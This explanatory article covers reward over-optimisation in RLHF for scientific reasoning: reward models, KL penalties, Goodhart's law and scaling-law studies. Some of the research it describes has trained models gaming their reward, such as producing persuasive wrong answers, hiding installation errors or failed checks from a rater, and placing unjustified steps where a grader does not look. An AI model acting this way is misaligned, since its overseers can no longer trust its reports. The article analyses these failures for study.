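# Reward over-optimisation in RLHF for scientific reasoning

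## What does a reward learned from human preferences measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as being helpful or explaining something well. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern method to 2017 experiments in which people compared clips of software agents playing Atari games. OpenAI applied it to instruction-following in its 2022 InstructGPT model and trained ChatGPT in much the same way. RLHF is now one of several training stages. A model usually learns to imitate good examples first, and often also trains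 on problems with checkable answers.

RLHF is an awkward fit for scientific questions because it collects only readers' opinions, and whether a reaction gives off heat does not depend on what a reader thinks of the explanation. If a developer optimises a model hard enough against a score built from these opinions, the score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, or while they get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The risk to scientific answers depends on what the score measures.

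### From comparisons to a score

Developers first fine-tune the model on questions with good answers, around 10,000 of them in the classic recipe, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. They then sample several answers to the same prompt from this model and ask a rater to compare them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Both answers in a pair may be wrong, because nothing in this step requires an answer to be true. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative the rater saw.

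Developers then train a reward model on the comparisons. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. To get from choices to numbers they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

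Equal scores correspond to an even split among raters. A gap of 1 in A's favour corresponds to about 73% of them choosing A, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, using the loss −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) for each pair.

The formula uses only the differences between scores to predict raters' choices. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, so no score means "true" or even "acceptable". From a reward of 3, a developer can only predict how often raters would pick that answer over another, such as one with a reward of 2.

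### What the policy maximises

In the last stage the language model goes back into training. The reinforcement learning literature calls it the policy: a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The policy answers a set of prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

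expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. The developer chooses β. A large value keeps the policy near the starting model, while a small one lets it move further to increase reward. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from the kind of answers the starting model produces, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable.

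The best possible policy for a given reward gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Real training only approximates this policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula to study why trained models agree too readily with their users.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF work, compares each answer's reward with the prediction of a separate value network and makes answers that beat the prediction more likely. It clips each update so that no single step moves the policy far. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), used to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), has no value network. It samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and credits each answer with the number of standard deviations by which its reward lies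 above or below the group's average. Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing any weights. It is convenient for experiments because raising n is an easy way to optimise harder against the reward model.

### When raters are wrong together

Take a question with two answers, one fluent and wrong, the other clumsy and right, and suppose that raters choose the fluent one in 70% of comparisons. The reward model that fits these choices best has

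r_wrong − r_right = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The wrong answer gets the higher reward because the raters preferred it. The reward model was trained to predict their preferences, and it does so perfectly.

Even a gap of 0.85 can have a large effect once a policy is optimised against it. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by exp(0.85/β), which is 7/3 when β is 1 and about 4,800 when β is 0.1. If the starting model gave the right answer a hundred times as often as the wrong one, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would give the wrong one almost fifty times as often as the right one.

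Collecting more labels measures the raters' preference for the wrong answer more precisely but does not correct it. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.42 to 1.27; with 10,000, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward model has unlimited comparisons and enough flexibility to fit them, the raters' bias reappears in the reward as a gap equal to the average log-odds of their choices.

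That result is also partly reassuring. Log-odds grow without limit as raters approach unanimity, so a few errors that nearly every rater catches can outweigh many that most raters miss. If 60% of raters favour the wrong answer in nine pairs out of ten, and 98% reject it in the tenth, right answers still get a very slightly higher reward on average. But a policy under strong optimisation can learn to avoid the errors that raters catch while still making the ones they miss.

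Ordinary carelessness is a much smaller worry. Suppose 90% of raters can see which answer is right, but inattention flips a fifth of all labels at random. The share of labels favouring the right answer falls from 90% to 74%, and the reward gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. The right answer still gets the higher reward, as it will so long as random slips flip fewer than half the labels. Experiments support this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately swapped chosen and rejected answers and found that reward models kept their accuracy up to a point, while their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80% on RewardBench, a standard test for such models, with a quarter of its training labels randomised, and 72% with three quarters randomised. Its score fell to 53%, close to guessing, only when every label was random.

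Real noise is less even than that. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. In a set of scientific questions, the hard ones are therefore likely to carry the weakest signal. Unlike disagreement, an error that the raters share doesn't show up in the data.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates how errors shared across raters shift the learned reward, taking as one possible cause the stress under which paid raters sometimes work. If a fifth of all judgements lean 15 percentage points in one direction, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward gap moves from zero to 0.12, however many judgements there are. The stress effect is a hypothesis, the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the effect in RLHF data, but the arithmetic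 holds for any shared cause.

Raters who share an employer and a set of instructions also provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data contain about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. Developers often check label quality by measuring how well raters agree, but that check is useless here because agreement also goes up when everyone makes the same mistake.

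In science, the obvious common cause of raters' errors is a shared misconception. Raters who believe that summer happens because the Earth is closer to the Sun will tend to choose explanations based on that belief. Shapira and colleagues list this preference for answers that match a rater's own beliefs as one of two plausible sources of bias towards agreeable answers. The other is a preference for replies that feel supportive, even when the rater knows they are wrong.

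### Correctness, judgement and the trained proxy

Three different quantities are called reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them for an experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

Developers ultimately want correctness, meaning that an answer is true or valid regardless of how it strikes a judge. Wen and colleagues measure it with unit tests for programs, or with several careful readers who have no time limit, and they note that expert judgement of this kind is too expensive to use at scale. Developers instead collect judgements from individuals with limited time. Wen and colleagues' own evaluators had three minutes for a question about a long text and ten minutes for a program. People in that position take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering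 or long. Their judgements measure plausibility, meaning how correct an answer looks to a given judge with the time and knowledge that judge has. Even these judgements are too expensive to collect for every answer during training, so the policy trains on a proxy reward, usually the output of a reward model fitted to such judgements. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the textbook, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

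This leaves two gaps. The first, between the proxy and human judgement, comes from the failings of the reward model. More data, a larger model or fresh comparisons can narrow it, and a person who reads the output can often tell when a policy exploits it. Wen and colleagues give the example of a summariser trained on word overlap with reference summaries, which produced text that scored well but that people could barely read. The second gap, between human judgement and correctness, comes from the failings of the judges. More labels of the same kind do not narrow it, and a person who reads the output will struggle to notice when a policy exploits it, because the answer takes advantage of what that person misses.

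Much of the engineering discussion concerns the reward model's failings. Lambert's lecture relays a list of error sources from John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO: the reward model cannot fit the preferences exactly, it overfits its training data, and the policy trains too hard against it. All of these treat the preferences themselves as the target, and the list leaves out raters' mistakes about chemistry. That is reasonable for matters of taste, such as preferring one poem over another, where there may be no fact that makes the preference correct, but a claim about a reaction mechanism can be wrong even if raters prefer it.

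### Which scientific tasks are at stake

"Scientific reasoning" covers work that differs a good deal in how far anyone can get at correctness.

Exam-style questions have a known answer, such as a number, a formula or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, so no rater has to form an opinion. This is called a checkable reward, and *DeepSeek-R1* used it for mathematics, code and logic. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a response can earn full marks even if its derivation is nonsense.

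Open-ended explanations have no answer key. There are many correct ways to explain why a catalyst speeds up a reaction without shifting its equilibrium, and even more partly correct ones. An expert with an afternoon could establish whether an explanation is correct, but a rater with three minutes will mostly report whether it seems plausible, so the 70% example applies to these explanations.

Research plans, hypotheses and predictions can only be tested in the future. A proposed experiment may turn out to be confounded once somebody runs it, and a proposed drug target may fail five years later. Nobody can check correctness while the model is in training, and even the best panel of experts with unlimited time can only give a better judgement of plausibility. Many experiments would treat this kind of expert review as the true standard, but for a research plan it is another proxy.

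### Judge models and rubrics

Much current training uses language models instead of people to make these comparisons. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a judgement by a strong language model at less than a cent. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model behind *DeepSeek-R1* on 66,000 pairs of answers to general, non-reasoning questions, with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judging every pair. DeepSeek queried DeepSeek-V3 four times per pair with the order of the answers shuffled, averaged the scores, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset.

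These are sensible precautions against random error and two known biases, position and length. They cannot correct a misconception in DeepSeek-V3, because asking the same judge again produces the same error. Human raters share misconceptions to some degree, whereas all judgments from a single model are subject to the same ones.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while model-generated preference data are low-noise and high-bias. The claim about model-generated data seems right. The claim about human data fits questions of style better than questions of fact, where non-experts may well share a bias towards the fluent answer.

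Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The reward is the share of criteria met, usually weighted. Lambert reproduces a prompt for generating rubrics for biology, physics and chemistry questions with a language model. The model is given a reference answer and must write 7 to 20 items per question, with weights up to 5 for essential facts and negative weights for common pitfalls. A typical item is that the answer "states" that total mechanical energy is the same before and after an event in a closed system.

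Checking whether an answer contains a sentence of that kind is far easier than judging whether an explanation is good. The reference answer also makes the reward depend partly on correctness, which a preference alone does not do. But the same prompt also allows items for clarity, style and helpfulness, and a false claim that no item anticipates does not lower the reward.

When a judge model scores answers directly during training, no separate reward model is needed to approximate its judgements, which removes that source of error. The judge's scores can still be wrong, however, and training directly reinforces answers that benefit from those errors.

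## Why can a rising reward go with falling correctness?

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". RLHF turns the reward into a target, so the law gives us reason to expect the reward to become a less reliable measure of the answers, but no way to tell how much less reliable. The reward might only overstate how far the answers have improved, or the answers might get worse while the reward keeps rising.

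### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, where selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate it. If a chemist retests the compounds with the highest readings in a noisy drug screen, most will turn out less active than they first seemed.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Suppose raters have seen explanations of up to 300 words, and the longer ones were better. A reward model fitted to their choices may give higher scores to longer explanations even at 3,000 words, where the extra length only makes the answer harder to find. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation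 and extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the link between proxy and goal can change suddenly.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a proxy without changing what made it correlate with the goal. For example, correct explanations may cite more papers than wrong ones, because people who know the literature also tend to know the facts. If the reward model gives higher scores to explanations with more citations, adding citations to a wrong explanation raises its score without correcting it.

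Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. For example, a model that could work out which steps of a derivation a grader checks could put an unjustified step elsewhere. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) considered the models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* too weak for this, and warned that their measurements might not carry over to models capable of it. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart do not require intent, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for their scores.

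### Noise alone does not lower quality

Suppose the proxy reward is an answer's true quality X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with X, and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer with proxy reward p is then a straight line in p. Its slope is the covariance of X with the proxy, divided by the variance of the proxy. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance is just Var(X), and so

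E[X | proxy = p] = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality has variance 1 and the error has variance 3, the slope is 1/4, so a proxy gain of 4 corresponds to a true gain of 1. Best-of-100 would on average return an answer with a proxy reward of about 5.0 and a quality of about 1.25. Selecting directly on quality from the same hundred answers would give a quality of 2.5. Noise therefore halves the possible gain, but best-of-100 still does better than best-of-10, which has an average quality of only 0.77.

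The slope is positive however large the error's variance becomes, so in this model more selection always raises expected quality, though by less than the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues prove the formula for normal errors, and an approximate version for small bounded ones. In their experiments, they also tracked a gold reward, a stronger score that supplied the labels for training the proxy but was not used to optimise the policy. The gold reward first rose and then fell. They concluded that this kind of noise was not the only cause, and they mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

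### One overrated answer in a hundred

A small example is enough to produce a fall. Suppose a model answers a scientific question in one of three ways:

- right and plain, with probability 0.30 and reward 1;
- wrong and plain, with probability 0.69 and reward 0;
- wrong and persuasive, with probability 0.01 and reward 1.5.

Best-of-n returns a persuasive answer whenever at least one of the n samples is persuasive, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n. It returns a plain wrong answer only if all n samples are, which has probability 0.69^n. Otherwise it returns a right answer, so its accuracy is 0.99^n − 0.69^n.

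| n | Right | Wrong and persuasive | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 64% | 3% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 1.02 |
| 30 | 74% | 26% | 1.13 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 1.50 |

With few samples, the main risk is that none of them is right, so drawing more helps. By n = 10 that risk has almost gone, and each extra sample after that mostly adds another chance of drawing the persuasive wrong answer. The expected reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice correctness falling.

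Training with a KL penalty gives the same pattern. The ideal policy's accuracy is 53% at β = 1, 79% at β = 0.3 and 17% at β = 0.1. Reducing the penalty at first lets the policy move far enough to find the right answer, but reducing it more lets the policy move past that answer to wrong ones.

Gao and colleagues used a small reward model to choose among a language model's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 described a tornado. Between the two, the small model's score (the proxy reward) rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and at 30,000 samples the gold reward was back up to 0.55, for an answer about potholes. The gold reward came from a larger reward model used in place of human judges. It did not measure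 correctness either, since it was higher for the pothole answer than for "A sponge".

### Why an accurate reward model can still fail

Developers often test a reward model by counting how many unseen pairs of answers it orders correctly. The reward model in the three-answer example would do well on this test. Among random pairs from the starting model that contain one right and one wrong answer, it would order 98.6% correctly. It errs only when a right answer is paired with a persuasive wrong one, which happens in 0.6% of all pairs drawn.

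The effect of selecting harder on a reward model depends on where the model's errors lie. The noisy reward model with variances 1 and 3 orders only two thirds of pairs correctly, yet selecting harder on it never lowers quality. Quality is eventually destroyed by harder selection on the model that orders 98.6% of pairs correctly.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review of the field for statisticians, explains this through regret, the gap in true quality between the best available choice and the one that optimisation makes. A reward model can have low average error on the answers in its data and still lead to high regret, because regret depends on the model's error on the answer that optimisation selects, and optimisation tends to select answers that the model overrates.

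### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is supposed to limit this damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail completely if the errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Very large errors are then rare, but they can still be common enough for the penalty to fail.

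To see how this defeats the penalty, suppose a fraction 1/t³ of the starting model's answers score above t. About one in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, gains at least 10 in average reward at a KL distance of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead favours answers scoring above a million needs them only once in 100,000 answers to gain the same 10, at a distance of only about 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

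This trick does not work with a light tail. If a fraction e^(−t) of answers score above t, the same gain of 10 takes about 10 nats of KL divergence at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the ideal policy's true quality without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise trace the outcome to the tail of the gap between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm, and find that long tails make harm more likely.

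Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed rewards. They scored random strings of tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its answers would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for a divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy. These results are decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. They are weaker evidence about other models, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

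If reward models have light tails, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think error and quality are probably not independent in practice, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The three-answer example fits their preferred explanation. It has no heavy tail, since no reward exceeds 1.5, and accuracy falls because every persuasive answer is wrong.

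The dependence can be much subtler than that. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores answers perfectly unless their quality is between −1 and 1. For those middling answers, it adds an error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. This reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. Even so, answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, and answers that score above 3 have an average quality of only 0.34, because most of those are middling answers with large positive errors. Far higher thresholds bring the average back towards 1, but never past it. A judge who recognises excellent work but is erratic about ordinary work would be enough to cause this drop in quality.

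### When raters see only part of what happened

The results so far assume errors in the reward without explaining them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives these errors from what raters cannot see. In its model, the rater observes part of what the policy did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then maximises how good the behaviour looks to the rater on average, which is a formal version of plausibility.

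Lang and colleagues' main theorem compares the policy that looks best to the rater with the policy that is best, assuming that what the rater sees depends in a fixed way on what happened. If neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, the one that looks best must have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the rater overestimates the policy more than they would the truly best one, which makes it look better. In "overjustification", the policy gives up real value to correct the rater's underestimates. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. Neither fault requires an intention to mislead, since the definitions refer only to the rater's errors and the value lost.

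In one of their toy examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. If the log contains no message about a package, the rater must guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed attempt. If the rater is trusting enough, the policy learns to hide errors, and in simulations it began to do so at exactly the level of trust the theory predicted. The same problem arises when a rater reads a data analysis but not the record of earlier analyses. If the rater assumes that no checks failed when none are mentioned, the policy earns more reward by leaving failed checks out.

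Making raters more suspicious does not solve the problem. In another example, the assistant's log shows no output after a successful installation, and a rater who takes this for neglect teaches the policy to print long, useless logs. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

Lang and colleagues show that a developer can correct for the rater's blind spots in some cases but not others, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. When two outcomes always look the same, the developer can learn only an average of their values from the rater's choices, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each outcome is. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons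 can show how much the rater would mind the suppression. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF picked the wrong behaviour, a version given the rater's beliefs picked the right one three times, one of them by luck. These toy problems use an artificial rater who follows the choice model exactly. Lang and colleagues consider that assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

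### When small changes in reward tip the balance

Sometimes the reward scores a bad answer as highly as a good one. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best policy for a given reward changes when the reward changes slightly. If a single answer is best, and every nearby reward also has a single best answer, the policy changes smoothly. If two or more answers tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can move the policy entirely from one to another.

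Ties are common when the reward depends only on the final result, because a valid derivation and an invented one can earn the same reward. A slight preference for brevity or a confident tone can then decide which one the policy learns to write. Developers can also use this effect deliberately, by adding a small bonus that breaks ties in favour of the better answer.

The cliff is this steep only for a policy that maximises reward alone. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness, limits the change in the policy to a fixed multiple of the change in the reward. The KL penalty in RLHF can have a similar effect, but the effect fades as the penalty's weight, β, falls. Suppose the starting model gives two tied answers equally often, and the reward for one then rises by 0.05. Under the ideal policy, that answer's share of the two becomes 51% at β = 1, 62% at β = 0.1 and 99% at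 β = 0.01.

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, which Xu interprets as a possible jump of this kind. Their experiment does not test that interpretation, because it compared models before and after RLHF, while the theorem concerns two almost equal rewards. In an experiment that comes closer, Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, slightly changing one of three reward models between runs, and found clear differences across tests of safety and human values. But Xu also describes variation between training runs as common, and comparing two runs cannot separate that variation from the effect of the reward. The theorem also concerns exactly optimal policies, which real training only approximates.

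### What would make over-optimisation mild?

In the three-answer example, the damage depends on the persuasive answer's reward of 1.5. If that reward were 0.9, just below the right answer's, best-of-n would return a right answer whenever it drew one. Accuracy would be 1 − 0.7^n, which is 97% at n = 10 and almost 100% at n = 100. The reward model would still overrate the persuasive answer badly, but errors below the top of the ranking don't affect hard selection. A reward model can therefore be wrong about many answers to a scientific question and still be safe to optimise, as long as no wrong answer the policy can produce outscores the right ones.

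It also helps if the starting model often gives right answers, because a little selection is then enough. If right answers made up only 3% of samples instead of 30%, and persuasive wrong answers still made up 1%, the best accuracy of best-of-n would drop from 88% to 48%, reached at around n = 45. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that best-of-n can be optimal if the developer chooses n well and the starting model covers good answers thoroughly, but that it suffers from reward hacking when n is large. They also construct a more cautious selection rule whose performance does not degrade as n grows.

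A cap on the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart by ruling out rare, extremely high scores. Rubric rewards normally have a cap, because an answer can at most meet every criterion. However, the cap does not stop a persuasive wrong answer from scoring slightly higher than a right one.

If the reward model's errors were independent of answer quality, optimisation would waste effort on them without making answers worse, at least if the errors had light tails. But this independence seems unlikely to hold for scientific explanations. A wrong answer can leave out the awkward exceptions and uncertain steps that a correct one has to include, so it can take whatever form readers find easiest to accept. A policy trained to raise its reward will tend to find that form.

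## How much optimisation is too much?

A developer who wants to stop before the answers get worse has to know where true quality peaks, which requires measuring it at many levels of optimisation. Quality differs only slightly between neighbouring levels, so human judges would have to make an enormous number of comparisons. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided these comparisons by using a large reward model in place of the judges, and several later studies copy their design.

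### A large reward model in place of people

The stand-in was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from human comparisons. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, with either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold reward along the way. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and a few had 6 billion. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

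Reward scores have no natural zero, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shifts each reward model's scores to give the starting policy an average of zero. It also scales the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 0.5 means that, by the gold model's scoring, the answers are on average half a standard deviation better than the starting policy's.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

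The results were easiest to describe in terms of the square root of the KL distance, d = √KL. With best-of-n the distance follows directly from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so best-of-1,000 lies 5.9 nats from the starting model. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

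reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that differ by method and by proxy. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how much gold reward the policy gains as it starts to move, and β describes how quickly those gains diminish as it moves further. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, and they mostly attribute the β term to extremal Goodhart.

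Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward equals βd.

As an illustration, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (these values are not from the experiments). The peak is then at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats and takes about 1,400 samples to reach.

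| Samples | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

With best-of-n sampling, the curve is very flat near its peak. Anything from 100 to 60,000 samples comes within about 7% of the best possible gold reward, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples. A developer who overshoots the peak a little therefore mostly wastes computing time.

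The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because its formula contains an exponential. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. The same change moves the best-of-n peak only from 1.6 nats to 2.8.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new results, since a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many datasets after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new gold rewards followed the curve. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw, which is that its slope becomes infinite close to the starting policy. They tried versions without this flaw, but these either made worse predictions at larger distances or needed an extra parameter.

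They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. This is a problem because the proxy reward is the only one of the two curves a developer sees in ordinary training.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave better results. As the proxy's parameter count grew, β fell roughly logarithmically for both methods. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so the smaller β means that the gold reward peaks later and higher. The trends were regular enough to predict the best gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

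More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them gained almost nothing. The reward models needed more distinct comparisons rather than more passes through the same ones. A reward model that guesses has a test loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

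They found no equally clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model of selection. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. A policy with a KL budget of K nats can in effect choose among about e^K answers, so it can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they contain no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed roughly √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations however far the policy moves. The smaller of the two limits applies, so the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K).

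To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with newer models. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests could distinguish it from √log M only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The fits also start at 600 comparisons, so the threshold of 2,000 may be specific to the older experiments.

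If the formula is right, robustness improves very slowly with more data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, which for best-of-n means ten times as many samples. Doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, which is a strong simplification. Aouad and colleagues also leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

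### People and answer keys as the standard

The rise and fall also appears when people judge the results. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues reported it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two years before Gao's measurements. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO with a range of KL penalties to produce policies optimised to different degrees against the same reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

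At 250 nats, the summaries had become strange, though they kept the rough gist of each post. In many of them, somebody "stubbornly postponees" something and the summary ends with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues also optimised against ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than it did with the learned reward models.

These results confirm with real people that a learned reward can be over-optimised. But any reader could spot the failures, which is not true of many errors in an explanation of a reaction mechanism.

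Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, come closer to scientific reasoning because they measured correctness against known answers. They collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model. They labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, and trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems, they sampled many solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest (best-of-n). With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem, a distance of about 5 nats, and then began to fall. They suggest that a wider search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

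This verifier was trained on labels from an answer key, not on human preferences, and selecting too hard against it still reduced the number of right answers. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require misled raters. A learned score that is wrong about some answers can be enough, even if nearly all the labels behind it are right. The labels did, however, count a solution as correct if it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The verifier may also have relied on shallow cues. A large model writing solutions with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which Cobbe and colleagues take as a hint that verifiers often use "relatively coarse heuristics".

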